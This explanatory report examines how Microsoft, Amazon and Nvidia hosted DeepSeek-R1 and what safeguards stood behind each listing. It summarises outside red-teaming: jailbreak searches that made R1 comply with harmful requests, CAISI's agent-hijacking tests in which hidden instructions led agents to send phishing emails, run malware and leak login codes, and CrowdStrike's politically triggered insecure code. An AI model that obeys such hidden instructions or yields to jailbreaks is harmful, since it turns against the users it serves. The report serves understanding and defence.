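# Why Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia hosted DeepSeek-R1 despite safety criticism

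## What did Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia offer, and when?

DeepSeek-R1 is an artificial intelligence model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Ten days later, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were all offering it to their customers. Outside testers soon reported that its safeguards against harmful requests were weak, and the three companies kept offering it. Their offers differed a good deal in how much of the work and control each company kept, and whether they had judged the model safe depends partly on those differences.

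### The model and its licence

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek said R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. According to DeepSeek's own figures, which Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1* model card reproduces, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

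The full model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. Only 37 billion of them are active at a time, according to the model card on Nvidia's *deepseek-r1* page. R1 is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer holds 256 sub-networks, or experts, and the model sends each token (a word or fragment of a word) to eight of them, as Erik Pounds explained in *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*, Nvidia's launch announcement. This saves computation but not memory, since all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory. At one byte each they fill roughly 671 gigabytes, several times what a single graphics processor holds, and Nvidia's demonstration ran on a server with eight of its H200 processors. Anyone could download R1, but few customers had a machine that could run it.

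DeepSeek also released six smaller models that share R1's name. It made them by distillation, training existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta to imitate R1's answers. The distilled models run on much cheaper hardware and behave like R1 in some ways, but they are different models.

R1 is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or alter a copy. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which is common in open-source software. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the material free of charge, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. DeepSeek summarised the terms as "Distill & commercialize freely!" Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia therefore needed no agreement with DeepSeek, and DeepSeek could not forbid a listing or attach safety conditions to it.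 The licence also offers the material "as is", without warranty. The distilled models are slightly less free because, as the software company Modular notes, they also follow the Apache 2.0 or Llama 3 licence, depending on the model from which DeepSeek built them.

Within three months, Microsoft used its right to alter R1, which did not require DeepSeek's consent. In April 2025 its subsidiary GitHub (2025) announced MAI-DS-R1, a version that Microsoft's AI division had post-trained, meaning it had trained the finished model further to change how it behaves. GitHub said this version "provides access to previously restricted information". Microsoft withdrew it on 27 February 2026 and, in its list of retired models, suggested any DeepSeek model in its catalogue as a replacement.

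### The app, the weights and the hosted copy

People say "DeepSeek" of several things, and a warning about one of them may not apply to another.

The DeepSeek app is the company's own chatbot, available on its website and on phones. DeepSeek runs the computers behind it and stores users' messages in China. DeepSeek alone decides which model the app uses and when to change it. The same goes for its paid interface for programmers (API), where a developer requests "deepseek-reasoner" and receives answers from whatever model DeepSeek has assigned to that name.

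The published weights are files that people can download and run without connecting to DeepSeek. Whoever downloads them supplies the computers, decides where the data goes and can retrain the copy. DeepSeek can publish a better version later, but it cannot recall or repair copies that people already have.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia hosted DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they ran copies of the model on their own computers and sold customers access to them. The host is responsible for the machines and the data that passes through them, and it chooses which version of the model to run and whether to alter it. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told customers in *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* that their inputs and the model's outputs "aren't shared with any model providers", which here means DeepSeek. Microsoft likewise describes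 its R1 as "managed by Microsoft", with no third-party dependencies.

Hosting DeepSeek-R1 in an American data centre met the objection that user data would end up in China, but it did not in itself make the model's answers safer. Azure and Amazon's servers ran the same parameters DeepSeek had trained, so any tendency to answer dangerous questions remained unless the host retrained the model or added a filter.

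### Six weeks of listings

Microsoft was the first of the three to offer R1, adding it on 29 January 2025 to Azure AI Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud where businesses find and use AI models. R1 joined a model catalogue (a platform's list of models from many developers) of more than 1,800 entries, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*. Customers could search for the model, click "deploy" and have a working key in less than a minute. In the announcement, Microsoft also promised distilled versions that would run locally on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows laptops, and referred to "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations".

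R1 appeared the same day on GitHub Models, where programmers can try models for free. GitHub's notice (2025) wrongly credited the model with computer vision abilities; the model cards of all three companies list text as R1's only input.

Amazon followed on 30 January, according to AWS, though some of its short notices are dated the 31st. Customers could deploy the full model through Amazon Bedrock Marketplace or SageMaker JumpStart, or import their own model through Bedrock's Custom Model Import, according to BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS*, which reproduces the announcement. Bedrock is Amazon's service for building applications on AI models, and SageMaker is its older, more technical service for machine learning. CRN's *AWS Adds DeepSeek's R1 AI Model To Amazon Bedrock, SageMaker* reported that Custom Model Import was used for the distilled Llama versions.

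Nvidia listed the model the same day. Nvidia, chiefly a maker of processors, offered a NIM, its packaged software for running a model. The news site ChainCatcher, relaying the announcement's original wording, described a preview on Nvidia's developer site, with a downloadable version to follow. Pounds put the speed at up to 3,872 tokens per second on one eight-processor server. Nvidia later revised the post to say that developers could also download the NIM and that it was in "general availability", meaning it was a finished product rather than a preview.

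All three listings went live before the network equipment company Cisco published its test of R1 on 31 January, so none of the companies could have considered that result before launching. They could consider it afterwards, and Amazon made a further decision on 10 March, when it introduced R1 as a managed model, which Amazon runs itself so that customers only send requests. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists three US regions, in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon.

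Amazon called itself the first cloud provider to offer R1 as a "fully managed, generally available model". Microsoft's endpoint had already been running for nearly six weeks, but Amazon's claim rests on the words "generally available". On 6 March, an Azure customer asked on Microsoft's support forum, *Is the DeepSeek-R1 model still in preview?* (Raisbeck, 2025). A Microsoft moderator replied that it was, and that preview features are not intended for production use. In this sense, the companies' early listings were provisional, at least on paper.

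### Who operates the model

In a marketplace deployment, which Amazon describes as "self-managed infrastructure", Amazon lists the model and the customer rents a server from Amazon, chooses its type and runs the model on it. For R1, this meant a server with eight H200 processors, according to AWS News Feed's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025).

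With a managed model, the cloud company runs the servers, and the customer sends text over the internet, receives text back and pays by the token. Amazon began offering DeepSeek-R1 this way in March. Microsoft had done so since January through its "serverless endpoint", which was labelled a preview.

Custom Model Import falls between the two. The customer uploads the weights, perhaps after altering them, and Amazon runs them. AWS wrote in March that "thousands of customers" had deployed DeepSeek-R1 models on Bedrock since January. Amazon's account of the same launch adds that they did so via Custom Model Import, which it describes as a route for customers' own versions of the distilled Llama models. Many of those customers, perhaps most, may therefore never have run the 671-billion-parameter R1.

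Nvidia offered its NIM as an online trial and as a download. Nvidia ran the trial itself, under separate trial terms. The download contained the model and software, which a business installed on its own or rented servers and ran without Nvidia. Pounds rightly presented this as an advantage for security and data privacy, but it also left the customer to manage the model alone. Nvidia states on its model card that R1 is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". Microsoft and Amazon did not own or develop the model they hosted either.

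| Start | Offer | Who operates the model |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Azure AI Foundry, serverless endpoint (preview) | Microsoft |
| 29 January 2025 | GitHub Models (preview) | Microsoft, through GitHub |
| 30 January 2025 | Bedrock Marketplace and SageMaker JumpStart | The customer, on Amazon's machines |
| 30 January 2025 | Bedrock Custom Model Import, for distilled versions | Amazon, with weights from the customer |
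| 30 January 2025 | NIM online trial (preview) | Nvidia |
| After the preview | NIM download | The customer, on hardware of its choice |
| 10 March 2025 | Bedrock managed model | Amazon |

The right-hand column matters for responsibility because a company that operates the model can filter every request and answer, and can switch the model off. Nvidia can do neither once a customer has downloaded a NIM.

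### Availability in late 2026

Amazon is retiring its managed version of R1. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists it as "Legacy" from 30 September 2026, with an end date of 30 March 2027, after which requests to it will fail. New customers can no longer start using it, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without activity. AWS's *DeepSeek-R1* model card gives the same end date and still lists the three US regions.

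Amazon seems to be retiring older open-weight models, so there is little reason to read this as a verdict on DeepSeek. It set the same two dates for models from eight other developers, including Meta, Google, Mistral and Nvidia. DeepSeek-V3.1, which Amazon added to Bedrock in September 2025, is also on that schedule.

Microsoft has probably already retired R1. Its retirement schedule, published by June 2026, listed R1 as "Legacy", meaning customers could still use it, and set its retirement for 13 August 2026. Under Microsoft's lifecycle policy, retirement dates cannot be extended, and a retired model returns an error to every request. Microsoft's Azure price list, *Empower enterprises to access top-tier models*, still included R1 in October 2026, but this is weak evidence that the model is still running, because the list also included the original DeepSeek-V3, which Microsoft had retired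 in August 2025.

Microsoft kept adding DeepSeek models. It added an updated R1 in June 2025, and within 36 hours Naomi Moneypenny (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that deployments had grown fourfold compared with the original. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a sister model, V3.2-Speciale, followed on 15 December, as RashaudSavage (2025) announced in *Introducing DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in Microsoft Foundry*, which uses the platform's new name. V4 Flash arrived on 30 April 2026, when RashaudSavage (2026) also promised the larger V4 Pro in *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page lists the finished release that replaced the preview of V4 Flash. Microsoft sells several of these models directly, which it says means that it bills for them through Azure, covers them with Azure's service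 agreements and supports them itself.

Nvidia has kept R1 available in the form that requires the least of Nvidia, as a download that customers run themselves. In October 2026 its *deepseek-r1* page still had instructions for downloading the NIM and running it on "your infrastructure of choice". Nvidia also added a newer DeepSeek model, V3.1-Terminus, to its developer site in October 2025, with the same notice that it neither owns nor developed the model (Nvidia, 2025). By the spring of 2026 developers were using DeepSeek's V4 models through Nvidia's trial service.

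## What safety checks stood behind each listing?

When the three companies listed R1, only Microsoft claimed to have tested the model for safety, and it published no results. Amazon recommended safety tools and left customers to set them up. Nvidia told developers to check for themselves that the model suited their purposes.

### Microsoft's statement

In its January 2025 announcement, Microsoft wrote that R1 had "undergone rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". It said that this work had involved automated tests of how the model behaved, as well as "extensive security reviews".

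Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. People or software can do this. In an automated assessment, a program typically sends the model a long list of prompts and a second model grades the answers. A security review usually checks the software, for example for malicious code in the model's files, so a model can pass one and still explain how to make a poison.

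On the day of the listing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the checks more modestly, telling investors that R1 had launched with "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning", according to Microsoft's transcript of the earnings call. Software therefore did at least some of the red teaming, and the "extensive security reviews" may have been mostly scans.

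Microsoft offers its customers an automated red-teaming tool, which gives some idea of what such testing involves. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o attacks the customer's application with hostile prompts, and another labels the answers, in some cases on a scale from "very low" to "high" risk. Microsoft has not said whether it used this tool on R1.

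Microsoft did not publish the prompts it used, R1's scores, or the score required to enter the catalogue. It also did not say whether it had tested R1 alone or with a content filter, which matters because a good filter can block harmful responses that the model would otherwise give. Microsoft claimed only that R1 had "undergone" evaluations, which does not mean that it did well in them.

The word "rigorous" also reveals little about the checks, because the industry has no agreed standard for such tests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged this in written answers to senators, citing a "dearth of consensus reference points" for identifying the most likely AI risks and evaluating them reliably. His answers appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the official record of a May 2025 hearing.

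Microsoft also moved fast, listing R1 on Azure nine days after its release. The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*, citing people familiar with the work, reported that Nadella and other senior leaders had pushed engineers to test and deploy the model, and called the turnaround unusually quick for a company of Microsoft's size. Nine days was enough for a substantial automated test, since software can send a model thousands of prompts in a day, but it left much less time for people to probe the model by hand or correct whatever they found.

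Smith described a more elaborate process for Microsoft's own Copilot assistants, most of which start from OpenAI models. OpenAI tests the model first, and a joint board of the two companies decides whether it is safe to deploy. A second board within Microsoft then reviews the application, and red teams often attack its features. Smith told the same hearing that Microsoft releases the product when the results are "satisfactory" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Microsoft has not said whether any such board reviewed R1.

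In February 2025, Microsoft repeated its statement about R1 and added that the checks were "similar to other models" on the platform, which suggests a routine procedure for the catalogue. Microsoft used milder language when it listed an updated R1 in June. Moneypenny wrote that the update had gone through "Azure's safety evaluations", but she did not mention red teaming. She also warned customers that researchers had found the update scored about the same as the original R1 on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and below other models.

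On its model card for R1, Microsoft states that it and outside researchers found R1 to be "less aligned than other models", meaning that R1 seemed to have had less training to make its answers safe. Microsoft warns of a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety benchmarks, but does not give the scores. The "Safety evaluations" section contains only a notice that the provider, DeepSeek, has not supplied the information.

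Microsoft last updated the card in December 2025, and it is unclear when it added the warning. Either Microsoft already knew in January that R1 was less aligned than other models and left that most useful result out of its announcement, or it found out later and its January tests were probably not very thorough. Microsoft later put the same warning on the card for its *DeepSeek V3.1* listing, so it did not treat the finding as a reason to keep a model out of the catalogue.

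The most concrete safeguard in the January announcement was Microsoft's content filter, Azure AI Content Safety, separate software that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. It is on by default, but customers can opt out. Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, a guide to the filters for OpenAI's models on Azure, lists hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and prompt injection (an attempt to override a model's instructions). The filter for R1 probably covers similar categories, but Microsoft's model card for R1 mentions only "a default configuration".

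### What Amazon and Nvidia left to customers

Amazon launched its managed version of R1 in March 2025, so it had more time than Microsoft before launch, and outside testers had already published their first results. AWS "strongly" recommended that customers use Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, along with its model evaluation tools. It did not report running those tools on R1 itself.

Guardrails can block harmful content, chosen topics, particular words and sensitive information, and check answers for invented facts. But a customer has to create a guardrail and decide what it should block. In AWS's example, the customer adds the word "politics" to a list, and the guardrail then blocks prompts that contain it. Customers also have to run any evaluations themselves, either by having software score a model for accuracy, robustness and toxicity or by having people judge its answers.

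The protections that Bedrock does switch on by default, such as encryption and access controls, cover the customer's data and not R1's answers.

Nvidia calls R1 "ready for both research and commercial use" on its model card. It asks developers to work with "their internal model team" to ensure that the model meets their industry's requirements and to deal with "unforeseen product misuse". Many of the developers who try a model on Nvidia's website have no such team.

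Nvidia also warns that R1 may give toxic answers, especially to toxic prompts, because its base model was trained on internet text that contains toxic language and social biases. The same warning would apply to almost any language model. Nvidia updated the page in July 2025, months after the first outside tests, and still did not mention that R1 was weaker than its competitors.

Nvidia says its security work on the downloadable NIM included using a safer file format, patching known software flaws and running internal penetration tests, in which staff try to break into a system. In a note about a software vulnerability, it also says that a NIM in its default configuration loads only "trusted models". That assurance concerns attacks on the computer that runs the model. Nvidia has since marked the R1 download as no longer supported.

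Neither Amazon nor Nvidia claimed in these documents to have tested R1 for safety. They may have tested it privately, but customers had no reason to assume they had.

### One harmful request on three platforms

Suppose a company has built a chatbot on R1 without adding its own safeguards, and a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making a bomb at home.

On Azure with default settings, a request to R1 first goes through Microsoft's content filter, which blocks it if it recognises it as harmful. If the user has hidden the request inside a jailbreak, a part of the filter that Microsoft calls prompt shields may detect the jailbreak. Microsoft explained in February 2025 that customers who also use its Defender for Cloud get an alert with details of the attack. R1 may refuse a request that gets through the filter. If R1 answers, the filter checks the answer too.

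R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Microsoft warns on its model card that this reasoning may contain more harmful content than the final answer, and suggests that customers consider hiding it. Otherwise, a chatbot's reasoning could show a user some details of how to make a bomb, even if its final answer refuses to help.

On Bedrock with no guardrail configured, Amazon checks that the customer has permission to use R1, encrypts the request and passes it to the model, whatever the request is about. Unless R1 refuses, Bedrock returns the instructions to the chatbot, which shows them to the user. A guardrail could have blocked the exchange, much as Azure's filter could, but the customer would have had to set it up beforehand.

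With a self-run NIM, requests go to a server that the company owns or rents. Nvidia never sees them, so it cannot block them or notice repeated requests. R1 may refuse here too, but if it answers, only a filter that the company has installed can block the answer. The company could also use a copy of R1 that someone has retrained to refuse less often, as the licence allows.

Azure customers who opt out of the filter, like Bedrock customers without a guardrail, depend on R1 itself to refuse harmful requests. In a later Microsoft test, R1 gave the harmful answer to 44% of queries.

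### Smith's testimony to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about American competitiveness in AI. Senator Jacky Rosen asked him how the United States should approach models from adversarial countries such as China, and whether such countries might use AI to promote an ideology or collect sensitive American data. Rosen had introduced a bill in February to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and another that week to extend the ban to federal contractors.

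Smith replied that DeepSeek had produced an open-source model and an app. Microsoft did not allow its employees to use the app and had not put it in its app store. He said this was because data would go back to China and the app created content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Rosen had raised both concerns.

He said the model was different because it was open, which had allowed Microsoft to "go in it, analyze it, and change the code in the model", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. He added that Microsoft and others had permission to do this "to remove the harmful side effects". He advised the senators to put security first "and then go forward from there". Rosen did not ask what Microsoft had changed or when, and moved on to a question about antisemitism.

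The word "code" was imprecise, because R1's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. To stop R1 from avoiding a political subject, engineers would usually post-train it on examples of better answers, since the weights contain no line of code they could find and delete.

### MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft had post-trained R1 by then. GitHub had announced the result, MAI-DS-R1, on 17 April, three weeks before the hearing. Microsoft wanted to "reduce CCP-aligned restrictions", meaning R1's avoidance of subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. It also wanted to make harmful answers rarer while keeping R1's ability to reason.

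According to its model card, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* was trained on 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, an existing dataset, and about 350,000 of Microsoft's own examples, in several languages, on topics where people had reported bias. About three-quarters of the examples were therefore meant to correct bias, and the rest to prevent harm. Microsoft had R1 generate the reasoning and answers for both sets.

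Microsoft tested for political restrictions with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 tended to block. It tested for harm with 320 queries from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the model gave the harmful answer. It ran both tests on the original R1, its own version and the AI search company Perplexity's post-trained version, R1-1776.

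| Microsoft's measurements | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Attack success rate, final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Attack success rate, reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Chemical and biological threats (answers) | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime (answers) | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Copyright (answers) | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |

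The post-training almost entirely removed the political restrictions. It also made the answers more relevant, averaging 3.62 out of 4, compared with 1.68 for R1. (Microsoft wrote in its summary and on the model's public download page that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" 99.3% of the samples, an obvious slip.) The model kept R1's reasoning ability, with all three models scoring the same on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

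MAI-DS-R1 was safer than R1, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The percentages work out to harmful answers on 141 of the 320 queries for R1 and 67 for MAI-DS-R1, or 74 fewer. Copyright queries account for 39 of those 74. Reproducing protected text may get a cloud company sued, but most people who worry about dangerous AI have other harms in mind. Without the 80 copyright queries, the attack success rate was about 34% for R1 and 19% for MAI-DS-R1. MAI-DS-R1 still gave harmful answers to 20 of the 52 cybercrime queries, compared with 27 for R1.

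Perplexity's version answered nearly all the blocked-topic prompts but gave slightly more harmful answers than R1. Removing Chinese political restrictions from a model does not make it safer in other respects.

Microsoft both trained and tested MAI-DS-R1, and the model card does not mention adding jailbreaks to the 320 test queries. A determined attacker could probably have obtained more harmful answers than the test did. Microsoft warned that the model might still be vulnerable to hostile prompts and that R1's previous limitations remained, "including security considerations". It kept the default content filter on for Azure customers.

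### Which model did Smith mean?

Smith did not name the model he was describing, but it was most likely MAI-DS-R1, which was new at the time. Microsoft had made it partly to remove the kind of political content Rosen asked about, and the "harmful side effects" in Smith's answer fit this purpose well.

There is little sign that Microsoft altered the R1 it listed in January. It announced tests and a filter that month but did not mention any change to the model. On its card for R1, it describes only DeepSeek's training. Microsoft listed MAI-DS-R1 separately, under its own name, and continued to offer the original. It also kept warning customers that the original was less aligned than other models, which it would have had little reason to do if it had already removed the harmful side effects.

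Smith said that it "was possible" for Microsoft to change the model and that the company had permission to do so, which is not quite the same as saying that it did so. Digital Watch's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek app for staff use* reported the stronger claim that Microsoft "had to alter the model", and noted that the company gave no technical details.

Rosen later asked in writing whether people could safely use models from adversarial nations. Smith replied that red teaming, automated assessments and security reviews "can be used" to find and reduce risks. He advised customers to adopt content filters and run their own evaluations, and did not mention changing the model.

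Microsoft did not say which version Smith meant. According to AI News, it gave no specifics about the changes and referred further questions to his testimony, so it remains uncertain whether Microsoft changed anything in R1 before 29 January. When Smith testified, a customer who selected "DeepSeek-R1" on Azure was probably still getting the model as DeepSeek had trained it, behind a filter that the customer could turn off. A senator listening to him could easily have concluded that Microsoft had repaired the model.

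## What did safety testers find, and would the platforms' safeguards have helped?

Outside testers found that R1 was much easier to misuse than the best American models. Several ran the model without a content filter, so their results do not show exactly what an Azure or Bedrock customer would have seen.

### The Cisco test

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published their test of R1 on 31 January 2025. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. Microsoft also used HarmBench to test MAI-DS-R1. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would make R1 comply. The researchers set R1's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0 so that others could reproduce the answers. Software identified refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks.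 The test cost less than $50.

The program found a working jailbreak for every request, an attack success rate of 100%. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that the rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1.

In Microsoft's test, which apparently did not use jailbreaks, R1 complied with only 44% of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. Cisco's program always succeeded, but it could keep trying, so the two results are compatible. Cisco counted any answer that complied with the request and did not report whether the instructions would have worked.

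Some readers commented under Cisco's post that other models had done almost as badly, and they had a point. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports scores between 36% and 96% for the four models other than R1 and o1. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 64% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 26% is probably a slip, since Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* has 36%, the bottom of SecurityWeek's range. The figure for GPT-4o below comes from one of the readers' comments, which gave it for "ChatGPT".

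| Model | Attack success rate | Successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | 26% | 13 |

R1 failed on only two more requests than Llama 3.1, a difference that could be chance. A model with a true failure rate of 96%, the rate Llama showed, would fail on all 50 of a random set of requests about 13% of the time. R1's 50 failures out of 50 are consistent with any true rate above roughly 93%. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance, since o1-preview's 13 failures out of 50 suggest a true rate between about 15% and 40%. The test shows that R1 was much weaker than o1-preview, but gives little reason to call it weaker than Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from an American company.

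Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test could not establish this because it compared finished models without varying their training methods. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI Defense, a product that tests models in a similar way, and its post recommended third-party guardrails to businesses.

Cisco did not say whose servers it used to run R1 or whether a content filter was on. Every attack succeeded, so there was probably no effective filter. An Azure customer therefore cannot tell from the result how many of the 50 harmful answers Microsoft's filter would have blocked.

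Later work by Cisco supports the readers' objection. *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 closed models, found that attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model, when the attacker could continue the conversation over several messages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models had found a maximum of 92.78%, for Mistral Large-2. In the newer study, the rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode switched on. A hosting company's settings can therefore make a model safer or less safe, and customers may not notice.

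### Anthropic's questions about biological weapons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. In February 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's R1 had done worse than basically any other model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

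Amodei did not claim that R1 was helping people to make biological weapons, though news reports could easily give that impression. He told Schneider, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way", and added that they might become so later that year or the next. He thought a model's power mattered far more than whether its developer had published the weights, and a model that was "not that powerful" was no concern either way.

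Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing in the same interview for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He gave no figures, but his colleague Jack Clark supplied some in September in written answers to a House of Representatives committee. Clark (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record* that Anthropic had tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, with 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons. Specialists had rated all 24 "concerning". R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

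The Claude models were clearly more cautious but still answered about half the questions. Representative Haley Stevens had suggested in her question to Clark that Claude consistently refuses such requests, which is inconsistent with these figures. Clark also wrote that neither R1 nor its update had capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". Anthropic's position in September was thus much the same as in February. It held that R1's safeguards were poor, but that the model was not yet good enough at biology for this to be very dangerous.

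### CAISI's evaluation

The most thorough comparison came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that compared R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through DeepSeek's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). It therefore tested the same kind of files that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were distributing or running.

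CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three, but when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that can act through other software, for example by reading and sending email. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or other material that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Ticong reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor authentication codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

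The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. R1-0528 was worse. In December 2025, CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and on a larger set of questions in Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with roughly 26% of the party's talking points.

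The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The findings on harmful answers are still credible, because even Microsoft, which was selling access to R1, warned customers that it was less aligned than other models.

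In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explained that it had tested the safeguards of American closed models with their developers' filters on, and those of Chinese open-weight models without any added filter. If it did the same in 2025, the filters account for part of the gap between 94% and 8%. A customer who used R1 behind Azure's default filter would have seen a result somewhere between those figures.

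By 2026 DeepSeek's models had become much more capable. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, roughly eight months behind the best American models. The original R1 had solved 16.7% of the tasks on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than their American equivalents.

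CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not safeguards. Its later assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, suggests that V4's safeguards were still weak. In that assessment, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. The other Chinese models tested, which seem to have included V4, answered them even more often. Amodei's reassurance in 2025 depended on models then being fairly weak, so it applies less well to V4.

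### Insecure code

R1 can produce bad results even when a customer asks for nothing harmful. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave R1 50 ordinary programming tasks and varied one line of background that had no bearing on the task, such as who the software was for. The researchers tried 121 versions of that line and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the full 671-billion-parameter model directly to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's app or API.

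CrowdStrike considered R1 a capable programmer. When prompts contained no politically sensitive phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the background line mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the answer in detail in its reasoning.

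The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times each, and 68 of the 250 answers (27.2%) contained bad code, about 20 more than the 48 or so expected at the normal rate. It picked this example from 121 versions, a few of which would have stood out by chance. It also used another AI model to grade the code, and that model agreed with a human grader 91% of the time in a check of 85 answers. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because the phrases that made a difference were ones the Chinese government objects to.

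CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It thought that political training might have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative things, and that this affected the code it wrote for them. CrowdStrike acknowledged that this was a guess, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that would settle it.

### What hosting changes

Running R1 on an American company's computers removed one of these risks, but controlling most of the others depended on filters and customers. The table compares the three typical arrangements with DeepSeek's own app.

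| Risk | Azure, default filter on | Bedrock, no guardrail | Self-run NIM, no added filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data stored in China | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Harmful answers | Reduced | Left to the model | Left to the model |
| Hijacking of agents | Perhaps reduced | Left to the model | Left to the model |
| Politically biased answers | Largely unchanged | Largely unchanged | Largely unchanged |
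| Insecure code | Largely unchanged | Largely unchanged | Largely unchanged |

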